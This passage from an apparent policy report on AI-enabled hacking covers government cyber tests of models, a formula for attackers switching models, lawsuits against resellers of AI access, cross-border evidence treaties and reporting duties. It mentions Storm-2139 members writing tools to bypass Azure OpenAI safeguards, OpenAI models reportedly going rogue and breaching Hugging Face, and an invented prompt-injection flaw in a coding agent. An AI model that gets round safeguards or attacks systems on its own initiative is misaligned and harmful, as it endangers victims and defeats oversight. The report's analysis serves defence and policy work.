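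The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. On a simulated small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Kimi refused no requests, and each success cost about $42. Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

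*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing cyber-related data from training. The company kept general coding skills but did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It literally met that aim, since hosted models had moved further ahead by then. The removal may have weakened Kimi in ways AISI did not measure, because the December tests did not cover exploit development, where Kimi K3 had trailed most.

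Both models failed on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network passed a security design review and has no deliberately planted way in. But GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so this result measures the model's ability rather than what a customer could get from it.

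None of these networks had staff defending them, and an AI agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a real attack would succeed.

### Attacks with open-weight models

Attackers are already using models whose weights are public. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models to coordinate attacks on Asian organisations. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. Other changes over the same period may explain part of the increase.

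DeepSeek could log the hackers' requests and ban them if they used its hosted service, but it would have no record of their requests if they ran the models themselves. The Chinese groups' use of DeepSeek also doesn't show that a ban drove them to it. American companies don't serve China, so these groups may have chosen a Chinese model from the start.

### A formula for displacement

A simple formula illustrates how much harm a block prevents when some attackers switch:

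reduction in harm = d(1 − s × q)

Here d is the share of misuse that the company blocks, s is the share of blocked attackers who switch, and q is how effective the substitute is compared with the original model.

For example, if 100 equally harmful attackers use a model and the company blocks 60 of them, d is 0.6. If s is 0.8, 48 of the 60 switch to another model. If q is 0.7, those 48 do 70% as much harm as they did before, which equals the original harm from 33.6 attackers. Adding the 40 attackers whom the company missed leaves 73.6% of the original harm. Blocking 60% of the attackers therefore reduces the harm by only about 26%.

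These values are invented, but AISI's and CAISI's tests give some idea of q. The table keeps d at 0.6 and s at 0.8. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average ExploitBench score for the top American models.

| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted models | q | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, running own code | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best US models: 20 of 41 | 0 | 60% |
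| The Last Ones, whole attack | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Best US models: 6 or 7 of 10 | About 0.15 | 53% |
| ExploitBench, overall score | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Top US models: 76.2% | 0.42 | 40% |
| The Last Ones, steps reached | Kimi K3: 17 | Best US models: 28.5 | 0.60 | 31% |
| Small company network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 | About 1 | 12% |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | 0 | 60% |

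Test scores measure harm only indirectly, and a few of these rows are based on just ten or twelve runs. A model that could break into Zero Energy in one of every five attempts would still fail all 12 runs about 7% of the time.

With Kimi K3, the reduction ranges from 31% to 60%, depending on whether the attacker needs a complete exploit or just help with the early steps. The reduction also depends on which hosted model the attacker has lost. The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 hacking cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, so someone banned from Opus 4.6 that summer could have found a substitute with a q close to 1 for those tasks.

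The true q may also be higher than the tests suggest, because AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker whose requests are often refused gets less from the hosted model than the testers did. AISI also calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models could always solve cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more than twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 at those prices. The price difference doesn't matter to someone using a stolen key, and companies that host GLM-5.2 may charge more or less than its developer does.

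The formula leaves out several things that would change the result:

- Delay: if switching takes a month of a year-long campaign, the switchers lose a twelfth of their time, and the reduction in the first example rises from 26% to about 29%.
- Deterrence: some people never try to misuse a model because they expect the company to catch them. They do not appear in d at all.
- Differences between attackers: if the 20% who give up are petty fraudsters responsible for only 5% of the blocked harm, the reduction falls to about 20%.
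- Lost warnings: a provider that can see an attack can warn the victims. Once the attacker moves to a private copy of an open-weight model, no provider can.

### Whether safeguards buy time

AISI calls the gap between hosted and open-weight models preparation time, during which defenders can use the strongest models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar help without safeguards. The gap protects defenders only because safeguards keep attackers from using the hosted models for that help.

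Zero Energy provides the best evidence for this view. Astra can do something that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to do in a dozen attempts, so an attacker blocked by Astra's safeguards has no good substitute yet. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best hosted models in 2027. If so, the safeguards would delay such attackers by months rather than years.

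Anthropic also found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in the cases it investigated up to August 2026. That may be because the safeguards kept attackers on weaker models, but Fable was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic could have missed some misuse.

Safeguards might also slow the progress of substitute models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. If American models refuse hacking requests, a lab that trains on their answers collects few examples of hacking. Zhipu's failure with Fable fits this explanation, but its success with another company's model shows that one weaker set of safeguards can easily undo the effect. Anthropic also found that distilled models can gain dangerous cyber abilities from answers that have little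 to do with hacking.

The opposing view is that attackers already have what they need, so the safeguards mainly burden honest users. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models are now extremely useful for various offensive tasks. Competition between hosted models can also erase the head start. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs weeks later, in spring 2026.

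The strongest evidence for this view concerns everyday security work. In Amazon's test, weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 does many short hacking tasks about as well as a leading hosted model from early 2026. A classifier that blocks such tasks does little to hinder attackers, yet Fable 5's safeguards triggered in nearly 5% of sessions at launch.

Supporters of open models also point to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack, and Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, takes the episode as a sign that closed models are not inherently safer. The episode shows that an open-weight model can be valuable to defenders in an emergency, and that defenders can switch models too.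 When a good substitute exists, a hosted model's refusal does less to stop attackers, but it also does less harm to defenders who are free to use the substitute.

The two views fit different kinds of request. Blocking requests that GLM-5.2 can already fulfill mostly inconveniences people, but if only Astra can fulfill them, a block keeps that capability from attackers for some months. A company could therefore test each new open-weight model on the categories of request it blocks, and relax the blocks where that model now performs as well as its own. Anthropic already does this for vulnerability searches.

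How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Faisal reports that the small company network Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into had antivirus software on every machine and followed baseline security guidance. Many organisations would need something closer to Zero Energy's careful design to withstand such models, and even that did not stop Astra. A small firm is unlikely to rebuild its network in a few months, so it would benefit mainly if the makers of its software used the time to find and fix flaws in their products.

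## Law across borders: reporting duties and action against attackers

An AI company can ban an attacker in any country, but it needs courts and police to seize the attacker's servers or arrest anyone. How much the courts and police can do depends mainly on where the attackers and their equipment are.

### What courts and governments can do after a ban

The company can start with a civil suit. American courts let it sue unidentified people as "John Does" and seek other companies' records, which may reveal their names. A judge can also order American internet companies to hand over a website that foreign defendants use, even if the defendants never respond.

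Prosecutors can indict (formally charge) a suspect who lives abroad. The suspect then risks arrest in any country willing to extradite them. Tom's Hardware's *Russian hacker faces up to 20 years in prison* describes a man who was extradited to the US over a phishing campaign that allegedly infected 80,000 computers. But Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens, so suspects from those countries are fairly safe if they stay home.

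Officials can also get the details of a public accusation wrong. In August 2026 the US Justice Department said the victims of Chinese hackers included the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. Two days later it called these institutions targets and said the hackers had breached only some of them, according to *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026).

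Governments can impose sanctions without catching anyone, freezing a person's or organisation's assets and forbidding others to do business with them. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it said had used generative AI to produce disinformation for Russian military intelligence. According to the Treasury, the organisation ran its AI tools on its own server so that foreign hosting companies could not block them. No AI company could have banned it from that server, but sanctions may make it harder for the organisation to buy equipment and services abroad.

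### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that resold access to the company's AI services. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen API keys for its Azure OpenAI Service, according to TechTarget. Microsoft reported in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that the network had collected login details that customers had accidentally exposed. Some members wrote tools to bypass the safeguards, others sold access to the tools, and the buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

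In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, under a seal that kept the suit secret from them. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to their operation. The complaint was unsealed in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

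In channels that Microsoft was monitoring, the network's members then guessed at the identities of the John Does and posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Some emailed the lawyers to blame other members. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft had not originally known the defendants' names or where they lived. In February 2025 it named four people as key members: Alan Krysiak of the UK, Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam, Arian Yadegarnia of Iran and Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong. These are allegations in a civil suit, not criminal convictions. Microsoft also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

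Little has been made public about what followed. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of cases that runs to June 2026, mentions the seizure of the network's domains but no arrests. It does report arrests in other cases. For example, Microsoft seized the websites of a phishing service called Fake ONNX in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026.

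Foreign law can explain only part of this difference. Of the four named defendants' countries, only the UK has a working extradition treaty with the US, but the list includes no arrests in the UK or the US either. Police may still be investigating or may have considered other crimes more urgent.

The suit clearly helped Microsoft identify people, which a ban alone would not have done, but how much misuse the suit prevented is harder to tell. At least four months passed between the discovery of the stolen keys and the suit, and Microsoft has not said how many of the network's customers found another reseller.

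An earlier case targeted Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. This suggests that action against a large supplier can make accounts scarcer, although Microsoft doesn't say how long the reduction lasted.

### Cases from 2026

The best-documented cases from 2026 concern criminal services that used AI, rather than resellers of AI access. The fastest arrests involved EvilTokens, which sold tools for taking over email accounts and finding ways to defraud their owners. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that the service charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Its AI tools searched stolen mailboxes for people who could approve payments and suggested whom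 to impersonate. Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes.

Microsoft reported EvilTokens to London's Metropolitan Police in August 2026. Police arrested two men in September and later released them on bail. With an American court's permission, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. EvilTokens used several companies' AI models, and OpenAI helped with the investigation. The arrests were possible because the alleged operators were in a country whose police were willing to act.

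RedVDS rented out cheap virtual computers that fraudsters used together with generative AI. In January 2026, Microsoft sued in the US and the UK while German and other European authorities seized servers, according to Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026). Microsoft (2026) reports that RedVDS had lost more than 95% of its infrastructure by March, but also that attackers often move to another service when it disrupts a widely used criminal one. Microsoft argues that repeated disruption raises attackers' costs. That is plausible, but the loss of servers doesn't show how much fraud stopped.

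Some cases have not yet reached a verdict. In November 2026, authorities accused three men of using AI deepfakes of chief executives and lawyers to defraud businesses of $129 million (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*).

Resellers in China are harder to reach. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who sell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. An American court can't easily freeze those payments. But the resellers advertise on GitHub, an American platform, and use accounts registered abroad, so American authorities could act against parts of the business without arresting anyone in Beijing.

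### How evidence crosses borders

Suppose French police want the conversations of someone who used Claude to attack a political party. Anthropic holds the logs in the US, where French police cannot search its computers. They can ask the US for help under the Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention), which both countries have joined.

French police first contact an American office that is on call around the clock and ask it to have the logs saved for at least 60 days. France then sends a formal request for legal assistance, American authorities get a court order, and Anthropic hands over the logs. Saving the logs first is essential because AI companies often keep text for only 30 days, and a committee of the convention's members found in 2014 that such requests typically took six to 24 months.

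The Budapest Convention on cybercrime opened for signature in 2001, and the US joined in 2006. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd member in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). China, India and Russia have not joined.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would speed up part of the process by letting police ask a foreign company for subscriber information, such as a customer's name, without going through the other government. This could identify the person who opened an account, but police would still need a formal request for the conversations. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. It has 52 signatories, but only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica have ratified it.

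The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, would extend similar tools to more countries. Members would have to criminalize certain computer-related acts, give their police powers to preserve and seize data, and help one another with evidence and extradition. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it, including the UK, Canada and Australia (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

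The US has not signed the treaty. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, argue that US absence would greatly weaken it because most of the data that foreign police want is stored in the US. The argument is especially strong for AI misuse, since American companies hold the logs of most of the models discussed here.

Critics worry more about requests that authoritarian governments might send. Russia proposed the treaty and wanted it to cover vaguely defined extremism. The final text is much narrower, and Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* notes that a country may refuse to hand over data if it suspects political persecution. That protects an AI company's users only if the government receiving the request is willing to refuse. Companies also fear that countries could use the treaty's hacking offences against security researchers, although the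 text acknowledges that these researchers have a legitimate role.

In January 2026, governments failed to agree on how far outside groups may take part in meetings about the UN Cybercrime Convention, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026).

### When the attacker's own state will not help

Neither treaty can force an unwilling government to cooperate. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored GTG-1002, so a request to Beijing for evidence would go to the government that allegedly backed the attack. The request could also reveal what investigators knew. Both treaties say that a country that refuses to extradite its own citizens should consider prosecuting them, but a state is unlikely to prosecute hackers who work for it.

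Other countries can still seize servers on their own territory, warn victims and impose sanctions. Courts can also act against criminals whose home country has not arrested them. In October 2026, Microsoft worked with Japanese police and obtained an American court order to seize domains belonging to three phishing services used by Chinese criminals, according to *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). Seizing domains disrupts an operation, but the people behind it can build another.

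A government has much more power over AI companies on its own territory. The US export order of June 2026 cut off Fable 5 worldwide within hours, and a legal technology firm with Canadian developers sued the government over it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

### What companies must report

Four laws require companies to report certain flaws or incidents to governments, but none explicitly mentions jailbreaks.

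| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Does it cover a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | Unclear, and only if attackers are using it |
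| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A powerful general-purpose model is involved in a serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Usually two to 15 days under the code | Only if it leads to serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only if it leads to catastrophic harm |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rule | A company learns of a security flaw in its product | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Two days | Unclear, but attackers need not have used it |

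The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They apply to software and hardware sold in the EU, including online services that a product needs to work, so they cover an AI app that customers install more clearly than a chatbot they use only through a website. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that steals files from a customer's computer fits this definition well, but a jailbreak that gets dangerous answers about pathogens fits less well because the product's security may be intact. If a researcher finds a flaw through good-faith testing and nobody has misused it, the company doesn't have to report it.

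The AI Act's reporting duties cover harm rather than flaws. The serious incidents that companies must report include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, gives them two days to report such a disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company that blocked a dangerous jailbreak before anyone used it would normally have nothing to report.

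SB 53 sets an even higher threshold for misuse, far above an ordinary jailbreak report. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, as well as some cases of stolen model weights, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

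China's rule applies earliest because it requires companies to report a flaw even if nobody has exploited it. The rule was written for network products and doesn't specify whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability. It also forbids people to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A researcher in China could therefore tell an American AI company about a flaw in its product, but could not safely send the details to CERT/CC for distribution to other companies.

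### One flaw under four laws

In this invented example, a company sells a coding agent in Europe, California and China. All four laws cover the company, which has also signed the EU code. A researcher discovers that hidden text in a code file can make the agent run an attacker's commands.

| Day | What the company learns or does | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports the flaw, and nobody seems to have used it | China's industry ministry, by day 2 |
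| 5 | Criminals are using the flaw to steal customers' files | The EU response team and ENISA, by day 6, with more detail by day 8; affected customers |
| 9 | An attack using the flaw has caused serious, irreversible disruption at a power company | The EU's AI Office, by day 11 |
| 14 | It releases a fix | The EU response team and ENISA again, with a final report by day 28 |

The company would not have to report the flaw to California unless the attack met one of SB 53's thresholds. The Chinese ministry would learn of the flaw at least three days before the company knew that criminals were using it, and 12 days before the fix.

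A government could use those 12 days to protect its own networks. It could also give the details to its intelligence agencies, which could use the flaw against foreign customers before they had a fix. The ministry would not need the researcher's exact prompt if the report described the weakness well enough for a skilled team to reproduce it.

There is some evidence of this danger. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the hackers got those flaws from company reports. After an Alibaba engineer reported Log4Shell to the software's developers in 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

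European agencies could misuse early reports too. Dozens of security experts warned in 2023 that the Cyber Resilience Act would give many government bodies details of unpatched flaws, and that the information could leak or help intelligence agencies. The risk is smaller than under China's rule because the Act requires reports only of flaws that at least one attacker is already using. The Act also lets authorities delay sharing a report with other countries in exceptional cases.

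If nobody has used the pathogen jailbreak, the European and Californian laws probably don't require the company to tell anyone about it, even though a government might be able to help test the fix. A law could cover this case by requiring companies to report severe jailbreaks without including the full prompt. The law would need a severity scale that both companies and officials accepted.

### Cooperation between governments

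Governments cooperate more on testing AI models than on catching people who misuse them. In November 2024, ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes, since renamed without the word "safety". Members have run joint tests to compare testing methods, including a 2025 exercise on how to test AI agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking ability. These tests help governments measure models in the same way, but the network has no police powers and does not handle requests for evidence.

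Its members have produced more directly useful results in smaller groups. For example, the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed defenders in both countries what attackers could do with the model. The testers did not need China's help because Moonshot had made the model public, but they could not have obtained the logs of Moonshot's hosted service without that help.

Official exchanges between the US and China have produced less on misuse. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement doesn't help with investigations of hackers or resellers. The two governments have also clashed publicly over distillation.

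Fraud may be an easier place for the US and China to start cooperating, because criminals steal from people in both countries and neither government would have to admit to spying. An AI company in either country could send evidence of a scam to the police there, who could pass it to police in the other. The two governments could do this without agreeing on distillation or on who may use American models, but each would have to trust the other not to misuse the evidence.
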